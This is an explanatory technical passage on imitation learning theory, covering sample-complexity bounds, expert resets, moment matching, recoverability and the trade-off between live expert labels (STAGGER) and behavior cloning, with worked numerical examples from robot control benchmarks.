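Even a good reward is useful only if the learner can find the behavior that earns it. Suppose an agent moves down a tree, choosing left or right 20 times, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences leads to a reward. If someone places the agent at the correct node for each step and asks only which way to go next, it has to compare two actions at each of 20 nodes, or 40 actions in total. With 30 steps, there are about 1.07 billion sequences to search but only 60 actions to compare.

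*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with |A| actions and T steps, standard IRL can need on the order of |A|^T interactions in the worst case. It can need that many even to learn a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum possible return. IRL may also have to search again for a good policy each time the reward changes. It therefore turns imitation into a series of reinforcement learning problems, even though imitation should be easier than reinforcement learning because the expert has already solved the task.

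This worst case requires a reward that gives no guidance until the end. GAIL's discriminator usually scores every step, so on many tasks the learner gets guidance earlier. In a large maze, though, these scores may be useless until the learner happens to reach a corridor the expert used.

### Starting rollouts from the expert's states

The recordings already contain the states an expert visits, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice from these states, a technique known as *expert resets*. In their first algorithm, MMDP, the learner trains backward in time. It starts from recorded states at the last step and learns what to do there. Then it moves to recorded states one step earlier, tries random actions, and finishes the episode with the policies it has already learned for the later steps. It repeats this back to the first step, learning a separate policy for each step. A second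 algorithm, NRMM, starts from recorded states at a randomly chosen step and trains a single policy for the whole episode.

The amount of practice now grows as a power of T instead of exponentially, which is an advantage on long tasks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, MMDP's bound with two actions and a training error of 0.1 is about 64 million interactions at T = 20, which is more than trying all of the roughly 1 million action sequences in the tree. At T = 40, the bound is about 1 billion interactions, while the tree has about 1.1 trillion sequences.

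However, because the policy now trains on the expert's states rather than its own, the worst-case gap is of order εT², as in behavior cloning. For standard IRL, it grows only linearly with T. Here ε is the average training error under the learned rewards.

Resets still have an advantage over cloning, since the rollouts show what happens after each action. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the agent should stay in the top two and the expert always keeps to the middle. The policy for the second step moves down with probability 10%, and all later policies go straight. A clone copies the expert by going straight at the first step, so it has a 10% chance of spending the other 99 steps in the bottom row, an expected loss of 9.9. MMDP learns to move up first, so that a slip at the second step ends in the middle row. Its expected loss is zero, even though its first action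 differs from the expert's.

Their practical method, FILTER, starts each rollout from a recorded state with probability α and otherwise practices from states the learner reaches itself. They compared it with cloning and an improved version of GAIL, using 25 demonstrations per task. Cloning already matches the expert on the walking tasks under these conditions, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than the improved GAIL on four of five tasks. An α of 0.5 worked better than 1 for walking, where the robot has to learn to start moving before it can match the expert's stride. In two mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, an α of 1 worked best, which fits the idea that starting from recorded states helps most when exploration is hard.

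Expert resets need a simulator that can start from any chosen state. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren et al., 2024) avoids this requirement by starting every rollout normally and training the policy on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's recorded steps. The recorded steps focus training on good states without resetting the policy to them.

Their analysis requires the learner only to do as well as the expert under each new reward, not to find the best policy for it. This is enough because if the learner does as well as the expert on average while the rewards are chosen to expose any difference, then no reward in the class will show a large gap between them. Orsini and colleagues had earlier tried mixing recorded steps into training and found only minor gains. On Humanoid, adding one recorded step for every 256 of the learner's own did significant harm. They suspect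 that the discriminator had overfitted to the recordings and gave those steps too much reward, so a team that tries the hybrid method should check for overfitting first.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Expert states make good starting points if the learner can behave like the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't, perhaps because a robot has weaker joints than a person or lacks a sense of touch. Expert states can then be poor starting points for two reasons. The learner may be unable to reach them. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get that far on its own. The learner may also be unable to continue from them as the expert did. A robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it, because the person who demonstrated the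 task found the edge by touch.

In both cases, practice from the expert's states is at best wasted. It can make the policy worse in the states the learner does reach, because a model with limited capacity may have to give up accuracy in some states to gain it in others. For example, a robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball would do better to practice layups.

There is no efficient general solution. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that without further assumptions the number of queries can grow exponentially with T, even if the learner knows the true reward and can ask the expert for the exact value of any action. The limit is computation and practice rather than demonstrations. Their other algorithm, STILE, needs only a modest number of demonstrations, but it has to know the environment's dynamics and compare every pair of policies in the class, which is impossible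 when the policies are neural networks.

They also assume *approximate policy completeness*. Each policy π in the learner's class and candidate reward r give two averages over the expert states. The first averages the greatest advantage over π that any action has in each state. The second is the largest average advantage over π that a single policy in the class can achieve. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest difference between these two averages over all choices of π and r.

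A small ε_Π does not require the learner to copy the expert's actions. A car that can only steer in steps of 2 degrees will almost never match the driver's angle, but if it stays in the lane anyway, it gives up little advantage. Under this condition, and with unlimited demonstrations, the gap for their reset-based algorithm, GUITAR, is at most

Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|R| / n),

where ε is the error of the policy search, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More practice shrinks the second term and more rounds shrink the third, but the first stays. With T = 100, ε_Π = 0.02, ε = 0.0001, 1,000 candidate rewards and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 2, 1 and 2.6 steps.

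Espinosa-Dice and colleagues count the condition as met if ε_Π stays below some constant as T grows, which makes the first term linear in T. The bound can still be large, since with rewards between 0 and 1, an ε_Π of 1 allows the learner to lose the entire return. The researchers also acknowledge that the condition ignores whether any policy can recover from a mistake. If every policy in the class has a 0.1% chance per step of driving off a cliff, and each such action can lose up to 100 steps of reward, ε_Π can be as large as 0.1. The first term is then 10, the same as the quadratic bound for behavior cloning.

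The better starting points are states that the best policy *within the learner's class* would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of the same robot doing the task imperfectly, or just playing, may cover many of the same states. GUITAR can start rollouts from a mixture of states from these recordings and from the expert's demonstrations, while still learning its reward from the demonstrations alone. The extra recordings help most if they include every state that the best policy in the class visits, each reasonably often.

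The experiments compared starting points on a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the learner had to find another way to the goal. Of the methods that used rollouts, only GUITAR solved it. Starting from the expert's states or from the normal position failed. In the other version, a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than the method that started from the expert's states.

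In a further set of walking tasks, the learner's limbs had different lengths and joint ranges from the expert's. Expert resets were impossible because the simulator could not put the learner's body in the expert's positions. GUITAR learned faster than standard IRL, and the cloned policies consistently did poorly.

In all of these comparisons, GUITAR's starting states came from the best policy the learner could play, which is what the learner was trying to find. The results therefore show how much ideal starting states can help. A team that has only a robot's clumsy early attempts should expect a smaller benefit, which will depend on how many of the useful states those attempts reached.

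## Comparing the guarantees by moment matching

The guarantees for behavior cloning, DAgger and IRL come from separate proofs in which ε stands for different errors, so it is hard to tell whether a bound of εT is better than one of μεT. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues derive all three guarantees from one idea, which extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. A *moment* is the average of some function of states and actions, such as the share of steps a car spends on the shoulder. If the learner matches the expert on a set of moments that includes the true reward, the imitation gap is zero. The methods differ in which functions they average and whose states they average over.

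### The performance difference lemma

The proof of DAgger's guarantee let the learner act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, and it charged at most μ for each wrong action. Keeping the exact costs instead gives an equation, the *performance difference lemma* of Kakade and Langford. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π) − J(π′) = E_π[ Σ A^π′_t(s_t, a_t) ],

where E_π is the average over rollouts of π, the sum runs over the T steps, and A^π′ is the advantage when π′ acts afterward.

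The proof uses the same replacement argument, with π acting for the first t steps and π′ for the rest. Raising t by one changes the average return by the average advantage of π's action at that step, and adding up these changes as t goes from 0 to T gives J(π) − J(π′).

Either the expert or the learner can take the place of π in the lemma, so the lemma and the definition of the gap together give three exact expressions for J(π_E) − J(π). Here Q(s, π) is the average Q of the actions π would take in state s.

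- Reward moments: E_πE[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ r(s_t, a_t)]
- Value moments on the expert's states: E_πE[Σ (Q^π_t(s_t, a_t) − Q^π_t(s_t, π))]
- Value moments on the learner's states: E_π[Σ (Q^πE_t(s_t, π_E) − Q^πE_t(s_t, a_t))]

The learner doesn't have access to the reward or the Q-values, so it can't compute any of these expressions. Swamy and colleagues turn each one into a game. A discriminator replaces r or Q with the function f in a given set that makes the expression largest, and the learner changes its policy to make the result small. If the set contains the true function, the gap can't be larger than the value the discriminator finds.

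Each type of moment requires different data. Reward moments require rollouts to show which states the learner reaches. Value moments on the expert's states require only recordings of the expert, because the learner can propose an action in a recorded state without carrying it out. Value moments on the learner's states require both rollouts and expert queries, because only the expert can show what it would do in the states the learner reaches.

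### Three bounds from one calculation

Let ε be the largest average difference per step that remains after training for any function in the set, as a fraction of the largest difference possible. Rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1 at each step. The learner's Q-values can differ by up to T, because one action can determine the rest of the episode. The expert's Q-values differ by at most μ, by the definition of recoverability. Each upper bound is ε times the corresponding largest difference times the T steps of an episode, leaving out constant factors of at most 2.

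| | Reward moments | Value moments, expert's states | Value moments, learner's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | GAIL, IRL | Behavior cloning, ValueDICE | DAgger, AggreVaTe |
| Largest difference per step | 1 | T | μ |
| Upper bound on the gap | εT | εT² | εμT |
| Proved lower bound | εT | εT² | εT |

A lower bound here means that a learner with error ε loses that much in some environment. ValueDICE is an adversarial method that can learn from recordings alone.

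Behavior cloning has no discriminator, but its bound fits in the same table. If a clone picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's states, the average difference under any scaled function is at most ε, so the gap is at most εT². The same reasoning applies to DAgger's labels on the learner's states.

As with feature matching, the upper bound for reward moments holds only if the set of functions can express the true reward. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, a 2020 analysis of cloning and GAIL, likewise concludes that reducing GAIL's gap requires a richer set of discriminators.

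### LOOP and CLIFF

Swamy and colleagues use two small environments to show what each kind of moment can detect. In CLIFF, a fall is permanent, like the ditch in the driving examples. LOOP is like the shoulder: the agent should spend its time in one state, and a single correct action brings it back there from the wrong one. The expert never visits the wrong state, so a clone has no data from it and may stay there.

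In the earlier CLIFF example, the learner had a 10% chance of going over the edge at the first of 100 steps and made no other mistakes. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of a wrong first move in LOOP, after which it keeps choosing the wrong action. It loses 10 steps per episode on average in both environments, but its error differs among the three games.

| | CLIFF | LOOP |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability μ | 100 | 1 |
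| Average steps lost | 10 | 10 |
| ε, reward moments | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ε, value moments on the expert's states | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ε, value moments on the learner's states | 0.001 | 0.1 |

In the reward game, the learner spends 10% of its steps in a state the expert never visits, so ε is 0.1. On the expert's states, the learner disagrees with the expert only at the first step, so ε is 0.001, as before.

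In LOOP, an expert labeling the learner's states disagrees with every action the learner takes in the wrong state, so the error rises to 0.1 and retraining can correct it. At the bottom of the cliff, all actions are equally useless, so labels collected there add nothing to the error.

Each bound gives exactly 10 steps in both environments. In CLIFF, for example, εμT = 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10. So the bound for value moments on the learner's states can't be improved when μ = T, although the general lower bound in the table is only εT.

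### Why a bound of εT can mislead

When matching rewards, the gap grows only linearly with T, whether or not mistakes are recoverable, and no expert queries are needed. Matching rewards therefore looks best from the bounds alone, but an ε of 0.001 is much harder to reach in the reward game when mistakes are permanent.

Over 100 steps, a reward error of 0.001 allows an average loss of 0.1 steps. If every mistake is permanent and equally likely at every step, the learner can make only about one mistake in 50,000 steps, while a clone with an ε of 0.001 makes one in 1,000. At T = 200, the same reward error allows only one mistake in 100,000 steps. The reward bound has one less factor of T than the cloning bound, but reaching the same ε becomes harder by that factor.

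Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, describe a related drawback: such bounds take ε as given and don't show how small it can become with a certain amount of data, so they can't be used to compare the power of different kinds of feedback. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to three sources: an imperfect search among policies, too few demonstrations, and a model class that lacks the expert's policy. More practice can improve the search, but it doesn't add demonstrations or enlarge the class.

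The search is also harder in the reward game. Swamy and colleagues prove that all three games can reach a small error in a number of rounds polynomial in T and 1/ε. In each round, one player makes a cautious no-regret update and the other chooses its best response. GAIL and DAgger apply the no-regret update to the policy, while maximum-entropy IRL applies it to the reward and searches for a good policy in response.

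This result concerns the number of rounds, not the work within each one. In the reward game, finding the policy's best response means solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and in the tree example the number of action sequences to search grew exponentially with T. Updating the policy cautiously instead may not avoid this difficulty, since a no-regret method for policies can be hard to obtain in this game, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. Each round is much easier in the value games because they compare actions on a fixed set of states.

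Rollouts also have to come from the real environment or an accurate simulator. A simulator learned from recordings may be wrong in the states where recovery matters. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) shows that data from normal operation control this error only if they cover those states.

### One bad state can still cost order T²

If one mistake can ruin the rest of an episode, no kind of feedback limits the damage from the mistakes the learner still makes. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a two-state environment. In the good state, one action keeps the learner there and the other moves it permanently to the bad state. The bad state incurs a loss of 1 per step and offers only one action, so the learner can't disagree with the expert there.

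If the learner chooses the wrong action in the good state with probability κ, its expected loss grows as in the ditch example and is close to κT²/2 when κT is small. This doesn't contradict the reward bound, because the error in the reward game also grows with episode length. With κ = 0.001, that error rises from 0.048 at T = 100 to 0.093 at T = 200.

To keep the loss proportional to T, the learner has to reduce κ in proportion to 1/T. Rollouts or expert queries may help it do that, but they don't change how much loss a given κ can cause. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about data, showing that methods that query the expert cannot improve on behavior cloning in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that they can when μ is small.

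Estimating μ before collecting labels is therefore worthwhile. Ross and colleagues point out that μ stays small if the expert returns, within a few steps of a mistake, to the states it would have visited anyway. With rewards between 0 and 1, a driver who always recovers within five steps has a μ of at most 5. At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that gives a bound of 0.5, or half the maximum reward for one step.

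The estimate also depends on the reward, because an expert who recovers quickly under one reward may not do so under another. A wrong turn onto a longer road loses no reward if the reward is for staying in the lane, but it may lose a lot if the reward is for arriving on time. Swamy and colleagues therefore define recoverability for the expert and a set of candidate functions together, and take the worst case over the set.

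### When inverse reinforcement learning should perform well

A single μ for a whole task can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a road runs beside a cliff for only five of its 100 steps. Those five steps may push μ close to 100, even if the learner never makes a mistake on them. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a doctoral thesis that revises the 2021 framework, therefore measures recoverability separately in each state.

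K^π(s) is the most that one action in state s can change the return under any candidate reward, compared with π's own choice, if π acts from then on. D(s) is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in state s. It is 0 if the two policies agree completely in that state and 2 if they never choose the same action.

If training solves the reward game exactly, its remaining gap is at most the value of either expression below for any policy π in the learner's class:

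- On the learner's states: E_π[Σ K^πE(s_t) D(s_t)]
- On the expert's states: E_πE[Σ K^π(s_t) D(s_t)]

The expression on the learner's states is small if the class contains a policy whose mistakes the expert could easily correct. Suppose such a policy, on the road with the cliff, is wrong 1% of the time on the 95 safe steps, where K is 1, and never wrong beside the cliff. Then D is 0.02 on each safe step, and the bound is 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 steps. With the same error rate and μ = 100, the bound εμT would be 95 steps.

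The expression on the expert's states is small if the class contains a policy that can recover on its own from the mistakes it makes in those states. This addresses a weakness of μ, which is defined assuming that the expert takes over after a mistake.

Swamy explains that both conditions can fail even when the learner drives well. Suppose the expert avoids skids by braking early and would handle one badly. A learner that often skids but always steers out safely gets a poor bound on its own states, because K depends on what the expert would do there. The condition on the expert's states can fail if the expert uses a narrow alley that the learner can't drive through. The bound counts mistakes in the alley even if the learner always takes the main road.

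The thesis therefore allows any reference policy π* to take the expert's place, including one outside the learner's class. The gap is then at most the expert's largest lead over π* under any candidate reward, plus

E_π[Σ K^π*(s_t) D*(s_t)],

where D* compares the learner with π*. In the skidding example, suppose the learner spends three steps of each drive in a skid and disagrees completely with the expert on all of them. If K is 50 for the expert, the original bound is 3 × 50 × 2 = 300 steps, which is longer than the drive. Now take as the reference a driver who is good at skids, with a K of 1, and who earns within 1 of the expert under every candidate reward. If the learner disagrees completely with this driver on two steps, the bound is 1 + 2 × 1 × 2 = 5.

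Choosing the learner as π* makes this bound tight by removing the disagreement term, but this is unhelpful because the remaining term is the gap that the bound was meant to estimate. The condition is useful when someone can identify a good reference policy in advance, such as an older controller that already recovers well. Even then, it doesn't account for how much practice is needed to find a good policy.

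The original games assumed that the learner's class contains the expert's policy, so perfect play would leave no error. The thesis concentrates on misspecified learners, whose class does not contain that policy. Swamy says this is why the thesis's results don't contradict Foster and colleagues' more favorable analysis of behavior cloning, which assumes that the class does contain it.

### Three algorithms on control benchmarks

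Swamy and colleagues also turned each game into a practical algorithm. They tested two of these algorithms on simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, where the experts' average returns were 2,154 and 2,585. Each result came from five training runs.

AdVIL (Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning) matches value moments on the expert's states and needs only recordings of the expert. Its discriminator learns a function with higher values for the learner's proposed actions than for the expert's recorded ones, and the policy learns to reduce that difference. The discriminator's learning rate was 100 times the policy's, so that the discriminator could approximate a best response to a slowly changing policy.

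With 5 to 25 demonstrations, AdVIL performed about as well as behavior cloning and ValueDICE in most comparisons. It needed 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, compared with 500,000 for ValueDICE. Training it for longer sometimes ruined the policy. Sudden large swings in the policy's loss after a long decline were a warning sign, so engineers can stop training in time without running the policy.

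These results don't show that AdVIL corrects compounding error, because behavior cloning with 25 demonstrations reached returns of 2,083 and 2,526, or 97% and 98% of the expert's. As with the earlier benchmarks, there was little covariate shift to correct.

AdRIL (Adversarial Reward-moment Imitation Learning) matches reward moments and needs rollouts. It computes its discriminator from stored data instead of training a second network. In the simple version that Swamy (2021) describes in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, each recorded expert step gets a reward of +1, and in round k, each learner step from an earlier round gets −1/k. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these rewards.

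The researchers compared AdRIL with GAIL and with SQIL, a similar method whose discriminator never changes. Each method received 5 demonstrations on HalfCheetah or 20 on Ant, and 500,000 steps of practice. AdRIL did better than GAIL on both tasks, and its performance did not collapse as SQIL's did. On HalfCheetah it also learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations than behavior cloning needed, which supports the idea that practice can make up for scarce demonstrations.

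The comparison with GAIL is less informative about the theory, since both methods match reward moments and have the same kind of bound. AdRIL's reinforcement learning algorithm also reuses old rollouts, which Orsini and colleagues found can greatly reduce the practice needed. Ho and Ermon gave GAIL 25 million steps on their versions of these tasks, 50 times as many as in this comparison. The comparison with SQIL is better controlled, because both methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm with similar settings.

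AdRIL also needed careful tuning. The researchers tried six intervals between discriminator updates and chose the one with the most stable training. On Ant they drew expert and learner trajectories equally often, a change that improved stability on some tasks but seriously hurt learning on others. Swamy's thesis adds that AdRIL doesn't recover a reward function, which saves computation but may make the result harder to transfer to another environment.

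DAeQuIL (DAgger-esque Qu-moment Imitation Learning) matches value moments on the learner's states. It collects expert labels as DAgger does, but in each round it also trains a discriminator to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's. The discriminator becomes the loss for that round's data, and the policy trains on the data and losses from every round. The guarantee holds if the policy class contains the expert's policy, or one that nearly matches the expert's moments on the states each policy in the class visits.

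Swamy and colleagues compared DAeQuIL with DAgger on a rocket-landing task, which they made harder by hiding the position of the lander's legs from the policy. Both methods quickly matched the expert, so DAeQuIL's more complicated loss brought no clear benefit. DAeQuIL did clearly better in a toy drone task where the expert passed trees on either side, but for that task they had chosen moments that suited the problem.

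## Deciding whether live labels are worth their cost

The moment-matching bounds assume that the learner has already reached a training error ε. Someone planning a project also needs to know how much expert time it takes to reach that error. The answer depends heavily on whether the expert's work is counted in whole episodes or single labels.

### Episodes needed when every state is separate

The easiest case to analyze is *tabular*. The learner keeps a separate table of actions over the S states for each of the T steps, so it can't generalize from one state or step to another. The expert is deterministic and labels N episodes, either by demonstrating them or by answering queries during the learner's rollouts.

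*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that behavior cloning then has a gap of order ST²/N. At each step, the chance of reaching a state missing from the recordings is at most about S/N. The clone has to guess in such a state, and a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the episode. Queries don't improve this rate in the worst case, an environment where every wrong action leads to a permanent dead end. Labels collected in the dead end aren't useful elsewhere, so the learner gets the most information by following the expert at every step, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

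The result changes if the dead end has a way out. Rajaraman and colleagues add a single action that leads back, which makes μ small, and give the learner at least T actions. With 100 actions and 100 steps, a clone that guesses at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never finding the exit, so its gap is still of order ST²/N. If the learner can query a live expert, the expert can name the right action, and the gap falls to order μST/N. Once N is at least ST, no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

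Knowing the environment's *dynamics*, the probability of each next state after each action, also helps and requires no queries. The MIMIC-MD algorithm splits the recordings in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. For episodes that leave those states, it uses the dynamics to find a policy that visits each state and action about as often as such episodes in the second half do. A car that has left the recorded states can therefore plan a way back. The gap is of order ST^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T when there are at least three states and the expert may be suboptimal.

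GAIL learns about the dynamics from rollouts. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares GAIL with cloning and DAgger by the number of expert episodes needed to reduce the gap to a target g. The table adds MIMIC-MD and gives the formulas' values for S = 50, T = 100 and μ = 5, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Expert episodes | For a gap of 5 steps | For a gap of 0.5 steps |
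|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | ST²/g | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| GAIL and similar methods | ST²/g² | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| MIMIC-MD, known dynamics | ST^(3/2)/g | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| DAgger | μST/g | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The numbers are huge because the learner has to fill in every table entry separately, so only the ratios between methods are informative. At μ = 100, DAgger would need as many episodes as cloning. Liu and colleagues write that adversarial methods need even more data than cloning, but these formulas support that only for gaps below 1. For larger gaps, the adversarial bound is lower, which is consistent with GAIL's good results with very few demonstrations.

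### Behavior cloning when all steps share one policy

A neural network usually applies the same weights at every step, so what it learns from one step of a recording helps it at the others. Foster and colleagues analyze this case by treating a whole episode as one training example. Let ρ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. The learner loses nothing if it never departs, and at most R, the largest possible total reward, if it does. The gap in expected reward between the expert and the learner is therefore at most Rρ.

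Minimizing the logarithmic loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable. If the model class contains B policies and one of them is the deterministic expert's, ρ is of order ln(B)/N, so the gap is of order

R ln(B) / N.

The horizon T affects the gap only through R, the maximum total reward. If each step earns up to 1, R equals T and the gap grows linearly with the horizon. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, R is 1 and the horizon has no effect. With 1,000 candidate policies, R = 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, the formula gives a gap of 0.7 steps.

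The tabular result is consistent with this. With |A| actions and a separate table for every step, there are |A|^(ST) deterministic policies, so ln(B) is ST ln|A|. Setting R = T gives ST²/N again, apart from the factor ln|A|. Using one table for all steps removes a factor of T. Rajaraman and colleagues had found the same effect for experts that follow a linear rule with d weights. Ignoring logarithms, cloning's gap is of order dT²/N if the weights differ at every step and dT/N if all steps share them.

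Foster and colleagues also prove that queries can't improve on the rate R/N in general when N counts whole episodes. For example, suppose one drive in N starts on a side road, the car stays on whichever road it starts on, and the two candidate policies differ only on the side road. After N episodes, there is about a 37% chance that none started there. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess means T wrong steps on one drive in N. The same is true whether the expert drove those episodes or labeled the learner's. Mistakes in this example are easy to recover from, with μ = 1.

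Foster and colleagues varied the episode length and cloned neural-network experts with learners of the same architecture. On a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between expert and learner for a given number of demonstrations did not grow with episode length. On artificial text made of nested brackets, the effect of length was related to how complex a network the task required, which enters the bound as ln(B). A learner with the expert's architecture can represent the expert's policy, so these experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold. They did not include learners that were too small or lacked the expert's information.

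### Where queries can still help

The lower bound is for the worst case over policy classes, and Foster and colleagues name three exceptions. The first is a task where the value function is simpler to learn than the policy. The second is an expert that gives more than an action, such as the cost of each alternative, which AggreVaTe uses. The third is a learner that can visit informative states the expert avoids. For example, the expert's choice at one junction might reveal which of 1,000 candidate policies it follows, but its normal route never passes that junction. Demonstrations would never include this choice, but a learner with a live expert could drive there and ask for the expert's choice.

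Whether the expert is deterministic also matters. If the expert chooses at random among actions, Foster and colleagues' general bound still doesn't depend on T, but it shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

A noisy expert can hurt cloning much more than it hurts learning from live queries. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that sees only a corrupted version of the expert's policy. The data needed to learn from recordings can then grow exponentially with the horizon, while live queries keep the growth polynomial and sometimes remove the dependence on the horizon entirely. For example, suppose 5% of the expert's actions are slips and any slip puts the car on the wrong road for good. Only one recording in 169 stays on the right road through step 100, and only one in about 28,500 through step 200. A learner with a live expert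 can return to the last point it knows how to reach and query the expert there repeatedly.

According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), this result holds only if the model class is finite and contains the clean policy, and if the learner knows how the corruption works. On-policy distillation is a DAgger-like method in which a teacher model gives feedback on a student model's text. The survey notes that the standard form of this method still failed at high noise levels in the experiments.

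### STAGGER: one label per rollout

All the results so far count whole episodes, even though neighboring states in an episode are often nearly identical. Li and Zhang therefore count individual labeled states. Their algorithm STAGGER, short for State-wise DAgger, asks for only one label per rollout:

1. Run the current policy for an episode.
2. Pick one of the visited states at random and ask the expert what to do there.
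3. Update the policy, using the logarithmic loss on this label and all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until there are N labels. To use the result, pick one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode.

If the learner's class contains the deterministic expert's policy, the gap is at most

μT (ln(B) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Cloning's bound looks less favorable in the same units. Reaching a gap of g takes about R ln(B)/g demonstrations, each with T labels. When R = T, that is T² ln(B)/g labels, compared with μT ln(B)/g for STAGGER.

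In the side-road example, 100 demonstrations of 100 steps give 10,000 labels but only 100 starting points. STAGGER's 10,000 labels come from 10,000 starting points, so a side road would have to be about 100 times rarer to be missed. This benefit doesn't require a live expert, since recording one step from each of 10,000 drives would work just as well. A live expert is needed when the learner's mistakes lead to states that no demonstration contains.

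Li and Zhang also analyze TRAGGER, a version in which the expert labels every state in each rollout. Its bound after N episodes is 2R(ln(B) + 2 ln(1/δ))/N. This has the same order as cloning's bound and doesn't depend on μ, so TRAGGER has no proven advantage over cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a live label costs C times as much as one recorded state and action. For the price of N live labels, the expert could record CN pairs, or CN/T complete episodes. Leaving out δ, the two bounds are

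- STAGGER: μT ln(B) / N
- Behavior cloning: R ln(B) / (CN/T) = RT ln(B) / (CN)

The horizon, the size of the class and the budget all cancel in the comparison, and STAGGER has the smaller bound when

C < R/μ.

| Total reward R | Recoverability μ | Live labels favored if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

For instance, if T = 1,000, R = 1,000, μ = 5 and ln(B) = 10, and a live label costs three times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER's bound with 100,000 live labels is 0.5. The same budget buys 300 demonstrations, which give cloning a bound of about 33.

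This rule compares upper bounds and ignores constants. Actual losses may be far below both bounds, and one bound may be much looser than the other. If the threshold is 200 and C is 5, the rule still favors live labels even if the threshold is ten times too high. If the threshold is 2, an error that large could reverse the result, so it is better to spend a day of the expert's time on labels and another on new demonstrations, then compare the two policies in rollouts.

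C can be measured by timing the expert at both tasks. At ten decisions a second, a driver records 600 pairs a minute. If judging an image takes three seconds, the same person labels 20 a minute, so C is 30. By the table, live labels would then be worthwhile at μ = 5 but not at μ = 50. The calculation doesn't account for accuracy, and labels may be less accurate when the person isn't controlling the car. A takeover may take less time per label because the person corrects a whole stretch of driving at once, as Li and Zhang acknowledge. When the expert is a program, C may be close to 1, and by the rule live labels are then the better choice whenever μ is below R.

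The calculation also leaves out rollouts. STAGGER needs one for every label, so 100,000 labels require 100,000 episodes. If each lasts 100 seconds, a physical car would have to drive for 116 days, or about half that if every run stopped at the state to be labeled. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) counts rollouts and expert queries separately for a different interactive method. The number of rollouts grows as 1/ε⁴, but the number that include expert queries grows only as 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 rollouts, with queries on 100 of them.

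### When only a few mistakes are expensive

Liu and colleagues point out that recoverability often fails in risky environments, where a single bad action can be very costly. Their method, AdapMen, has the expert take over only when the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p, measured by the expert's Q-values. The gap is then at most

pT + δεT²,

where δ is now the share of steps on which the expert takes over, and ε is the learner's error rate on the data from those steps. With T = 100, p = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1 and 2 steps. Behavior cloning with the same ε has a bound of 100 steps.

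Raising p lowers the number of takeovers but lets more small mistakes through. If serious mistakes are rare enough, a suitable p keeps the whole bound roughly linear in T, even when μ is large. The rule requires a good estimate of how much each action would hurt performance, so it is better suited to a program that can compute one than to a person watching a screen.

### STAGGER on four control tasks

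Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with episodes of 1,000 steps and neural networks as experts. When live and recorded labels cost the same, STAGGER did better and was more stable over ten runs. With half as many labels, it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks. Its advantage was larger on the harder tasks and smaller on Ant and Hopper. They suggest that live labels could be worthwhile on Walker2D even at three times the price of recorded ones.

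These results apply to very small datasets. In a follow-up on the same tasks, each method received 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two. Cloning received its labels in order along consecutive demonstrations, so 400 labels covered less than half of one episode. STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 different rollouts, so some of its lead may come from more varied data rather than from the expert's corrections. Cloning on states drawn from many demonstrations would be a fairer baseline. On most of these tasks, cloning from 25 full demonstrations would leave little for live labels to improve.

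The theory also doesn't fully cover the experiments, since the proofs assume a finite set of actions and these robots have continuous ones.

### Adding labels to existing recordings

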